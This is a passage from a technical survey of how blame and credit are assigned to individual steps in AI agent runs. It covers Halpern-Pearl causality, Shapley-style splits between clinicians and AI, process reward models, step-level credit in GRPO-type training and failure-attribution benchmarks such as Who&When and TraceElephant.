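Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, apply the but-for test under a changed set of circumstances, which they call a *contingency*. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match would burn it down. If the second arsonist had not dropped his match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second match a cause of the fire and each wrong entry a cause of the rejection.

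Halpern and Pearl have to limit which contingencies count, or too many events would qualify as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, but his throw didn't actually break it. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that the supposed cause would still produce the outcome under the contingency, even if events between the cause and the outcome stayed as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If that stays true and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

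An agent can produce the same pattern. Suppose it deletes a database at step 12, then at step 20 runs a script that would have deleted the database but finds it already gone. Only step 12 caused the loss, but to get that result, the analyst has to include in the model the fact that the script found nothing. In a model with only the two commands and the missing database, both commands would count as causes. Halpern and Pearl accept that the answer depends on the model, and argue that the disagreement should be about which model describes the events better.

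Halpern (2015) later proposed a stricter rule in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The analyst may keep other events as they were but may not change them. Under this rule, two events are each a cause if both were needed, but if either was enough, only the pair is a cause and each event is "part of a cause". The older definition gives the same answer in both situations, so a developer can learn more from the stricter one about how many things need fixing.

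A more detailed description of the outcome can also separate the two errors. Halpern shows that each event can become a full cause if the model includes how the fire started. Similarly, if the tax office lists every wrong entry, each error is a but-for cause of its own item on the list. Evaluators can often get this detail by recording which tests failed as well as the overall result.

### Degree of responsibility

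Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses this account to define an event's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. Events that are not causes have a degree of zero.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is essential, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. On the form with two wrong entries, one entry would have to be right before the other mattered, so each error has a degree of 1/2. With three wrong entries, the degree is 1/3 each. In the first tax example, where the task failed only because the agent both copied wrongly and skipped the check, each error has a degree of 1.

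These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. In the 6–5 election, they add up to 6. They also ignore how likely each error was, although that likelihood can greatly affect the Shapley value. If the agent in the first tax example skipped the figure in only 1% of its checks, the Shapley values would be about 0.35 for the wrong copy and 0.64 for the skipped check, but the degree of responsibility would still be 1 for both.

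There is some evidence that this measure matches ordinary judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group. The measure predicted these judgments better than either a simple but-for test or a rule based on how far each member's answer was from the right one.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An investigator could assess an agent's error the same way, by averaging its responsibility over the situations that the agent had reason to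 think possible at that step. The definition leaves out intentions and what else the person could have done, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgment.

### When a person and an AI act in turn

All these definitions assume that the analyst knows what would have happened after each change. If chance affects the outcome, even good data may not show what would have happened. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients, and one treatment fails for a particular patient. The other would certainly have failed too if the same patients resist both, but would certainly have worked if each treatment cures exactly the patients the other doesn't. The cure rates are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

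Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming that better luck never makes a result worse, whatever action came before it. In the example, this means that the same patients resist both treatments. The assumption lets them infer a run's luck from its record, then estimate how that run would have gone after a different action. Restarting an agent, by contrast, draws new luck for everything that follows.

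The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides each one. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and used drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

Some of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. To measure that part, Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a mixed case in which the patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI later act as they would have done after the drugs. The chance of success is then about 0.374. The other 0.446 comes from the drugs' influence on the patient's condition:

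0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446.

Later actions therefore account for 45.6% of the effect and the patient's condition for 54.4%. As with the two errors on the tax form, these shares depend on the order in which we change the two. If we first changed the patient's condition while keeping the later actions as they were, then attributed the remainder to those actions, the two parts would still add up to 0.82 but would usually differ from the ones above.

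The next step is to divide the 0.374 between the two decision-makers using the Shapley value. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate what happens if only the clinician responds to the change, only the AI responds, or both do. A decision-maker who doesn't respond repeats their original actions. They suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen the AI's responses should receive 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10. That leaves 26.5% for the AI's later actions and implies that the clinician's later actions account for about 19%.

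They also examined 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised a failed treatment's chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The separate effects of the clinician's and the AI's responses sometimes differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%, so adding them up would have given a badly wrong total. As the clinician trusted the AI more and overrode it less often, the clinician's share of the effect through later actions fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

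A clinician with a zero share can still be responsible for an outcome if they could have stepped in and didn't. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance) distinguishes responsibility for what someone's actions caused from responsibility for failing to prevent an outcome, such as a patient's death while the doctor is absent. An investigation into a person who supervises an AI needs to examine both. The measured effect of the person's decisions also depends on the AI they work with, because a new version might respond differently to the same override.

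The analysis has to include everyone and everything that could have affected the result. Sharma tested a method that could change only the agent's actions, and it attributed to the agent every loss that a faulty message had caused. In the $28 case, its result was that the agent should have shipped the goods at the start, when it had no evidence that the payment had arrived. Similarly, an analyst who replays only the AI's side of a treatment can find fault only with the AI.

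Including the person is difficult in practice. Triantafyllou and colleagues could estimate the clinician's responses from 100 samples because the clinician was a simple program. A real clinician can't treat the same patient repeatedly without remembering the earlier attempts, so an analyst would have to predict the clinician's responses with a model. Any error in that model would change how the analysis divides credit between the person and the AI.

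## Estimating a step's contribution without extra runs

Restarting from an earlier step is impossible with real patients, and with most agents it takes too much compute for everyday use. Three families of methods instead use existing records to estimate what each step contributed.

| Approach | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a value model | Past runs and their outcomes | Training, then one prediction per step | Estimated chance of success after each step |
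| Question a language model | The record of one run | One question per step | A stated probability or rating |
| Compare collected runs | Several runs of the same task | Arithmetic on outcomes, sometimes with an extra pass through the model | A credit for each step, used in training |

### Training a model to predict success

A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of a run. Math-Shepherd was an early example from mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. Xi, Liao and colleagues point out in *AgentPRM* (2025) that actions on a website are harder to classify, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back with little loss. They instead train their model on two quantities, which they call *promise* and *progress*.

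Promise is Q(h, a), the agent's chance of success after taking an action. Progress is the change in promise from one action to the next. If M_t is the model's prediction for action t and Q̂_t is the target it should match, training minimizes the sum of two squared errors:

½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]².

The number β sets how much the second error counts. Suppose the targets for two consecutive actions are 0.50 and 0.60. A model that predicts 0.55 and 0.65 is off by 0.05 on each action, and so is a model that predicts 0.55 for both. Only the progress term distinguishes them, because the first model correctly predicts an increase of 0.10 and the second predicts no change.

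In a deterministic environment, an action's progress equals its advantage. If the environment responds at random, progress also includes the luck in the environment's previous response. In the earlier invented run, the progress for step 4 would include the losses from both the failed patch (0.20) and the server fault at step 3 (0.15).

The targets could come from restarting the agent at every step, as in Math-Shepherd, but Xi and colleagues use a cheaper method called *temporal difference learning*. It builds each target from the outcome of the run and the model's own predictions for later steps:

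Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γM_t − M_{t−1}.

Here r_t is the reward, which is zero until the last step, γ is a discount for delay, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 1, the model predicts 0.5 after step 8 and 0.7 after step 9, and the run succeeds at step 10. The changes at steps 9 and 10 are then 0.2 and 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the target for step 8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. With λ = 1, the target is 1, the same as the outcome. A smaller λ makes the targets less noisy but more affected by the model's errors.

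Xi and colleagues tested the scores by using them to guide a search. At each step, the agent proposed several actions and the search kept the partial runs with the highest scores. With eight partial runs and eight proposals for each, a 3-billion-parameter agent scored 76.0 on WebShop, compared with 54.5 when a model of promise alone guided the search. The gain was large on TextCraft, a crafting game (56.7 against 44.3), but negligible on BabyAI, a simple grid world (89.8 against 89.1). These results show that the scores help an agent choose between actions, but not that the difference between two scores accurately measures what a step contributed.

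*Divergent Paths* describes a model that makes use of other attempts at the same task. A fixed text encoder turns each action and observation into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines these into a single point for the whole run. The researchers trained the network so that successful runs of a task land close together and away from the failed ones. For a new task, they average the points of a few successful runs and do the same for a few failures. If a new run lies at distance d_s from the first average and d_f from the second, its estimated chance of success is

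e^(−d_s) / (e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_f)).

A run at distance 2 from the successes and 3 from the failures gets 0.73. The same calculation works on an unfinished run.

The tests covered customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and left out tasks on which an agent always succeeded or always failed in ten trial runs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. With about 33 labeled runs per task, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across benchmarks and agents. With two successes and two failures per task, the model did at least as well as the best simpler method with eight of each. The researchers also used a version of the model during training to stop runs whose outcome already seemed clear, which cut training compute by up to 47.3% with little change in the final success rate.

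The AUROC figures are for finished runs, where failure may be obvious by the end, so they are weak evidence of how well the model evaluates individual steps. The model's input also excludes the agent's written reasoning, because including it didn't improve the predictions. That could affect step credit, because in the runs that Shen and colleagues examined closely, the chance of success usually fell when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. A model given only actions and observations can't detect the diagnosis until it affects what the agent does.

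### Asking a model about each step

Asking an existing model how a run is going takes less work. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with *decision models*, which answer a question with a choice or a score between 0 and 1 instead of free text. It compares three decision models and three setups of general language models, varying both the question and how much of the run the model is given.

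The *value* question is whether the task will succeed after the action. The *progress* question is whether the action helped achieve the goal, whereas progress in AgentPRM is a change in probability. The model's input is either the run up to the action or the whole run, with any outcome label removed. Only the value question about an unfinished run matches this report's definition of value.

One ALFWorld task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. At step 6 the agent put the mug away cold. It then took the mug back, carried it to the microwave, opened the door at step 9 and heated the mug. Given only the run up to each action, a decision model called JEV scored the mistaken placement 0.79 for progress and opening the microwave 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. Hindsight raised the score of the necessary step, but the useless placement still scored fairly well.

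Hindsight also makes the value question nearly useless for telling steps apart, because the correct answer is the same for every action in a finished run. Liu and colleagues tested this on 462 ALFWorld runs, each with some actions that completed part of the task and some that changed nothing. With the whole run visible, JEV's scores for the two types differed by 0.36 on the progress question but only 0.05 on the value question. The gap was larger on the progress question for all six models.

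They then used JEV's scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. Each action's credit was the usual credit for the outcome plus half the difference between the action's score and the average score for that group of runs.

| What JEV saw | What it had to answer | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reward for the outcome only) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| The run so far | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
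| The run so far | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| The whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| The whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When JEV chose the actions itself, it completed only 42.9% of the same ALFWorld tasks, so a model can be useful for scoring steps that it would not have chosen. JEV did worst on tasks whose steps have a fixed order, such as heating the mug before putting it away, but the agent it helped to train did especially well on them. Scoring every action cost between $22 and $30 per training run.

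The value question was at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues used each answer as it stood, not the change from the previous answer, so a useless action in a promising run would still get a high score. Their error ranges come from evaluating each trained agent repeatedly, not from repeating the training, and the figures for outcome-only training come from an earlier paper. Small differences in the table are therefore not good evidence that one question is better than another.

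### Why a single reward credits detours

Training methods can also get step credit from the runs they already collect. A common starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times. If run i has outcome R_i, every step in it gets the credit

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, illustrate this with a detour on a shopping site. In one run, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In another, it clicks "next page" from the same results page and fails. With only these two runs in the group, GRPO gives "next page" a credit of −1 and both item clicks in the successful run a credit of +1, so training makes the wrong click more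 likely.

With enough runs, an action that lowers the chance of success will occur more often in failures, so its average credit will be lower. But a group often has only eight runs, so the noise is large. More runs would not solve harmless detours. If an agent can always go back after a wrong click and still succeed, credit based only on the outcome won't discourage that click.

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, looks for situations that occur more than once in the group, such as the results page in this example, and compares the actions that the agent took there. Each action gets a return that shrinks with the delay before success:

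R_t = γ^(T−t) R,

where T is the last step, R is the outcome and γ is a discount. The step credit is the return minus the average return of all the actions at that page, divided by their standard deviation. *State2State* (2026) writes the full credit as A = A^E + ωA^S, where A^E is the credit for the whole run, A^S is the credit for the step, and ω is a weight.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent buys the item directly after clicking it. Clicking the second item gets a return of 0.95³ = 0.857, because three more actions follow before success. Clicking the first item gets 0.95, and "next page" gets 0. The step credits are +0.60 for the second item, +0.81 for the first and −1.41 for "next page". The right click now gets more credit than the wrong one, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent later recovered. "Next page" gets a large penalty after a single failure, although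 it might have worked on another attempt.

GiGPO needs no extra runs and almost no extra compute, but it does need situations to recur. This happens often in games and online shops, where agents return to earlier screens. A coding agent's files and messages are rarely the same twice, so most of its steps would have nothing to be compared with. Two visits to the same page can also differ in what the agent remembers and how many steps it has left.

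### Looking back from a success

Another family of training rules starts from a different observation. If an action is more common in successful runs than in the agent's runs overall, it probably helped. The *hindsight ratio* measures this:

ρ = Pr(action | situation, success) / Pr(action | situation).

By Bayes' rule, the numerator equals Pr(action | situation) × Q / V, where Q is the chance of success after the action and V is the chance of success before it. The ratio is therefore

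ρ = Q / V.

The advantage is Q − V, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when the advantage is positive. In an earlier example, an agent chose an action in only one run out of ten, the action had a 90% chance of success, and V was 0.18. Half of the agent's successes would include that action, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 is half of 0.18. The hindsight ratio is therefore 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which equals Q / V = 0.9 / 0.18.

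It is hard to estimate how often successful runs include a given action when almost every action is unique. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes HCAPO, which shows the agent's own model the successful ending and measures the likelihood the model then assigns to each original action. It divides this likelihood by the average over all the actions in the run, limits the result to a set range, and multiplies it by the discounted outcome. Training combines the product with GRPO's credit for the whole run.

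The average over the run is a rough substitute for the formula's denominator, which should be the likelihood of the same action without knowledge of the ending. If an agent would almost certainly open the task description whether or not it went on to succeed, the true ratio for that step is about 1. But if the model assigns the other actions in the run only half that likelihood, HCAPO's estimate is well above 1 before the limit applies. The method also can't show where a failed run went wrong, because multiplying by an outcome of zero makes the hindsight value of every step zero.

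Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, estimate the ratio without the extra pass through the model. They assume that the same action always brings the same response and that the chance of success depends only on the current situation, not on the history or the steps left. The ratio is then the chance of success in the next situation divided by the chance in the current one, and the credit is its logarithm:

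log ρ = log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s).

The method estimates Φ by combining all the runs of a task into one network, in which identical situations share a node. Success nodes get a Φ of 1 and failure nodes get 0. Every other node gets 0.95 times the average Φ of the nodes that follow it, weighted by how often the agent moved to each. The factor of 0.95 penalizes long routes.

In the shopping example, the results page leads once to each of three places. The second item's page leads back to the results, the first item's page leads to success, and the next page leads to failure. If x is Φ for the results page, then

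x = 0.95 × (0.95x + 0.95 + 0) / 3,

which gives x = 0.43. The wrong click leads to a page worth 0.95x, so its log ratio is log 0.95, or −0.05.

| Click on the results page | GRPO | GiGPO's step credit | GraphHCA's log ratio | GraphHCA's step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second item (wrong, then recovered) | +1.00 | +0.60 | −0.05 | +0.48 |
| First item (right) | +1.00 | +0.81 | +0.79 | +0.91 |
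| Next page (run failed) | −1.00 | −1.41 | −3.76 | −1.39 |

The log ratio correctly gives the wrong click a slightly negative score. For "next page", the calculation uses a minimum Φ of 0.01 because zero has no logarithm. GraphHCA then compares each action with the average for its situation, as GiGPO does, and this makes the wrong click's score positive again. The failed click lowers the average so much that the wrong click, a harmless mistake, scores above it.

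Zhu and colleagues compared the methods as ways of training small agents.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO | 89.5% | 93.8% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

The gains on ALFWorld are large and fairly consistent. On WebShop, they depend a lot on which baseline figure is used. For the 7B model, Tan and colleagues report the same 73.8% for HCAPO as in this table but only 66.1% for GRPO, a 7.7-point gain. HCAPO is 1.6 points worse than the GRPO figure in this table.

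These settings also favor GraphHCA. Its agents remember only their last two exchanges with the environment, so it is reasonable to assume that earlier history matters little. That would be a poor assumption for a coding agent that reads a misleading file at step 5 and still relies on it at step 50.

### How small errors spoil the differences

A model can predict outcomes well and still give poor credit to individual steps. Suppose its estimate of the value after step t is wrong by e_t. Its estimate of the value change is then

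(V_t + e_t) − (V_{t−1} + e_{t−1}) = d_t + (e_t − e_{t−1}).

If the errors in the two values have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, the error in the value change has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). A run that loses 0.60 over 30 steps loses an average of 0.02 per step. With a typical error of 0.10 in each value, the error in the change is 0.14 if the errors are independent, about seven times the average loss. Errors at consecutive steps are probably similar because the histories are almost identical, so they partly cancel. But even with a correlation of 0.9, the error in the change is about 0.045, more than twice the average loss.

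AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on whether successful runs score higher than failed ones. Halving all of a model's probabilities would leave its AUROC unchanged but halve every estimated value change.

A model's predictions of the chance of success can be right on average and still drop at the wrong step. In the Matplotlib run, the agent's chance of success fell from about 28% to almost zero when it searched for the wrong class at step 6. A model that didn't account for the effect of that search might keep predicting about 28% until the first symptom appeared at step 31, and so place the drop there. Among all the runs in which the model predicted 28%, the agent might still succeed 28% of the time.

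Because all the steps in a run share one outcome, a value model learns less from them than it would from the same number of independent examples. A thousand runs of 50 steps provide 50,000 training examples but only a thousand separate outcomes. Win-probability models in sport have the same weakness. In a simulated, simplified version of American football, where the true chance of winning is known, this sharing made the fitted models more biased and more variable. The models needed wide error ranges to include the true value about as often as they should. The problem may be worse for agents, because researchers have records of many professional football games but often only a few attempts at a given task.

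### When the scoring method reverses the sign

A model's errors in judgment can also depend on how the run is presented to it. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) scored the steps of an agent that answered 100 questions from PubMed, a database of medical research. Each question had three specific answers and "none of the above", and each run had 11 steps, such as planning, searching for evidence and drafting an answer.

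Zhang and Li had a language model assign a probability to every answer before and after each step. They converted the probability p of the correct answer into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and used the change as the step's value. This value measures the change in the language model's estimate, not in the agent's chance of success.

Zhang and Li scored each step in two ways, first giving the evaluator only the record, then adding a summary of the record that a language model had written beforehand. In 48.3% of comparisons, one method scored a step as helpful and the other scored it as harmful. When they repeated the same method, the score switched between helpful and harmful only 0.3% of the time, so random variation in the evaluator's answers can't explain the disagreement.

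In one illustration, a search raises the log odds from −0.2 to +0.4, a gain of 0.6, when the evaluator sees only the record. When the evaluator also sees the summary, the log odds fall from +0.5 to +0.1, a loss of 0.4. If the summary shifted both scores by the same amount, the shift would cancel in the subtraction and the two results would match. The summary must therefore affect the score before the search differently from the score after it.

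A further experiment suggests why this happens. Before the search, the agent had no evidence, but 97 of 100 longer summaries still described some specific answer as supported. The evaluator may have treated these descriptions as evidence, so the real evidence added less when the search found it. Zhang and Li then told the summarizer to use only explicit evidence and to mark anything else as missing. In the 65 cases where the search found evidence, the average change rose from −1.9 to +3.9.

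That explanation may not account for all of the 48.3%. The main comparison used shorter summaries, which Zhang and Li didn't check for unsupported claims, and it covered steps of every type. A difference in sign also counts the same whether the changes are large or tiny. Still, a developer who switched evaluators or added a summary halfway through a study could reverse the sign of many credits. Averaging the two methods' credits wouldn't show which sign was right.

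### Checking the scores against replay

A score that measures a step's contribution should agree with the results of replacing that step and continuing the run. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*) tested this on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also tested how consistent the replay results were with each other.

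Zhang chose four points in each of 43 runs, 172 points in total. At each point, the agent continued 16 times after its original action and 16 times after each of four alternatives. The step's credit was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang then repeated the procedure with new random seeds, which brought the total to 27,520 continuations.

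The two sets of credits had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.330. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their order. They can differ greatly when a few steps matter a lot and the others hardly matter. Suppose one set of replays gives five steps credits of 0.60, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and another gives the same steps 0.55, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Pearson's correlation is above 0.99 because both sets give the first step by far the largest credit, but Spearman's is zero because the other four steps are in reverse order.

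Something similar may have happened here, since only 3 of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero. Adding continuations improved the first measure much faster than the second.

| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

The order was more reliable within a run, where the median Spearman correlation was 0.600. However, Zhang could calculate a correlation for only 29 of the 43 runs, because in the others at least one set gave all four steps the same credit. The ranking therefore has some value, but even 80 continuations per step in each set left most of the order uncertain. This noise also makes it hard for any other score to agree well with the reference.

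Using earlier data with three continuations per action, Zhang compared replay credits with two scores that need no extra runs: an adaptation of HCAPO's hindsight score, and ratings of −1, 0 or 1 that a 72-billion-parameter judge gave each step. The median correlation within a run was 0.019 for the hindsight score, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.114 for the judge. The judge's correlation is weak, though unlikely to be due to chance, and it may partly reflect a pattern that is easier to detect, such as certain types of action tending to matter more.

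A score could still be useful if it found good places to intervene. Zhang tested this on 30 failed runs. After each score picked one of the four points, Zhang used the first set of replays to find the alternative action that had worked best there, and the second set to measure how often that action led to success. At the points the hindsight score picked, the alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than a rerun of the original action.

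That gain could have come from the choice of action alone, so Zhang applied the same procedure at randomly chosen steps. Steps chosen by the hindsight score did only 3.3 points better than random ones, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Those chosen by the judge did 3.5 points better, with an interval from 0 to 9.0. A simple rule that picked the step where the agent had been least confident in its action did as well as the hindsight score, and the two chose the same step in 23 of the 30 runs. These results don't establish an advantage over random choice, but they don't rule out a useful one.

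This recovery method also needs extra runs, because choosing the best alternative required 64 continuations at each point. In a later test that allowed many more points in the same 30 runs, choosing the alternative by replay raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, again with an interval that included zero. The evidence comes from one agent in one simulated household.

### Why a poor ranking may still help training

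HCAPO improved agents on ALFWorld, but Zhang's adaptation of its score barely agreed with replay. Both findings can be true because training depends on which actions work better than others in the same situation, not on which step in a run mattered most.

A standard result in reinforcement learning makes this precise. Training adjusts the agent in proportion to each action's credit times the gradient of log π(a | h), the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose a method adds an arbitrary amount b(h) to the credit of every action available at a given history. Its average effect on training is

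Σ π(a | h) b(h) ∇log π(a | h) = b(h) ∇ Σ π(a | h) = b(h) ∇1 = 0.

A method could add 0.5 to the credit of every action the agent might take at step 3 and subtract 0.5 from the credit of every action it might take at step 9. This could change which of the two steps ranks higher in a run, but it wouldn't change the average direction of training. The probabilities of the possible actions at each step always add up to 1, so the extra amounts cancel on average. They could still make training noisier or steadier.

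Training also averages over thousands of actions, so a score only slightly better than chance can still help. The score may only need to discourage actions that change nothing, as JEV's progress scores probably did. All these methods also keep the credit for the outcome, which limits the damage from a poor step score.

It is less clear whether hindsight itself adds anything. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent for six updates each, one with a score that used the outcome and one with the same score without that information. Both started with 77 successes on 128 tasks. The version with hindsight ended with 70 and the other with 72. The test was weak because only 7 of the 96 groups of runs in the version with hindsight contained both successes and failures, so the score had few chances to make a difference.

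## Asking people and models to name the decisive step

Most developers who want to know where a run went wrong read the record, or ask a model to read it, and look for one step to blame, rather than restarting the agent or training a value model. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a standard task with Who&When, the benchmark on which AgenTracer scored 20.7% and 37.3%.

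Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering real-world questions. For 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team to suit the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents with specialties such as web browsing. Each run is labeled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason in plain language.

A judge has to find the same agent and step. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the run. In the first, the judge reads the whole record and names the step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops as soon as it thinks a step is wrong. In the third, a binary search, it decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

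Small errors of judgment compound quickly in the last two methods. If a judge wrongly flags one sound step in twenty, it has a 38% chance of reaching an error at step 20 without a false alarm. If it picks the correct half of the run 80% of the time, it has a 26% chance of finding the right step in a 64-step run, which takes six rounds.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One's runs, the best accuracy for the step was only 8.77%. Naming the agent is easier because a team has few agents, and each usually takes many steps.

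### Earliest error or last chance

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such errors, they take the earliest. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run τ with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

This depends on what happens after the correction. The steps before t stay the same, while later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that phrase means nothing goes wrong after step t. Correcting the first error would then rescue any task that can still succeed at that point, so the first error would always be the decisive step, however small it was. The annotators instead looked for the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective.

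AgenTracer uses a similar definition but lets the real system continue after the correction. It may therefore pass over an early error because the system later makes another.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account which agent was responsible for catching mistakes. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier should have caught it two steps later, they label the verifier's step as decisive.

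The earlier tax example shows how much the answers from these rules can differ. The agent copied a figure wrongly at step A, then skipped that figure when it checked the form at step B.

| Rule | Step it picks |
|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction leads to success (Who&When) | A, the wrong copy |
| Earliest action that was wrong on the evidence and contributed to the failure (Traverse) | A, the wrong copy |
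| Earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable (TraceElephant) | B, the skipped check |
| Largest fall in the agent's chance of success | B, the skipped check |

Traverse is the benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. A judge that follows Traverse's rubric perfectly would choose the wrong step for this run on TraceElephant.

### How well models match the labels

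TraceElephant has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single coding agent. It records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer who sees only the agents' outputs can't reliably tell what went wrong. When they removed the inputs and the system description from TraceElephant, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

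They compared the three original methods with two that use an agent as the judge. One agent searches the record for whatever it needs. The other also searches the record to propose candidate steps, then reruns the system from those steps to test them.

| Method | Step accuracy, correct answer supplied | Step accuracy, no answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| One step at a time | 16.7% | 12.5% |
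| Binary search | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Agent that searches the record | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Agent that also reruns the system | 33.3% | 27.6% |

Rerunning the system raised the score by only three points, or about seven runs. The score still depends on matching a label, so the judge would lose credit if a rerun showed that the label was wrong.

Newer models do better on Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked five recent commercial models directly to name the decisive step. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on runs by the algorithm's teams (GPT-5.6 Terra, 33 of 63 runs) and 39.3% on Magentic-One's runs (Claude Opus 4.8, 11 of 28). The margins of error are about 12 and 18 points, but the improvement over Zhang and colleagues' 8.77% is too large to be due to chance.

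Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the internal activations of small open models contain information about the decisive step that the models' answers don't show. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to recognize the labeled step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the runs by the algorithm's teams, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. The probe beat every prompt on step accuracy for all seven open models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

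The paper concludes that the models encode the answer but fail to express it. That is possible, but the probe was trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark, Who&When, while the prompted models had no such training. Part of the gap between them may come from the probe learning what the benchmark's labeled steps tend to look like.

Shen and colleagues report that leading models also do poorly on Traverse, a benchmark covering several thousand failures, and that strong models have low step accuracy on LongRCA, a benchmark of long runs.

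### How reliable the labels are

The three experts who labeled Who&When spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. They discussed these cases until all three agreed, then checked each other's work.

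For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement between annotators before any discussion. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Discussion can produce a single label for the cases where annotators disagreed, but it can't show that the label is correct.

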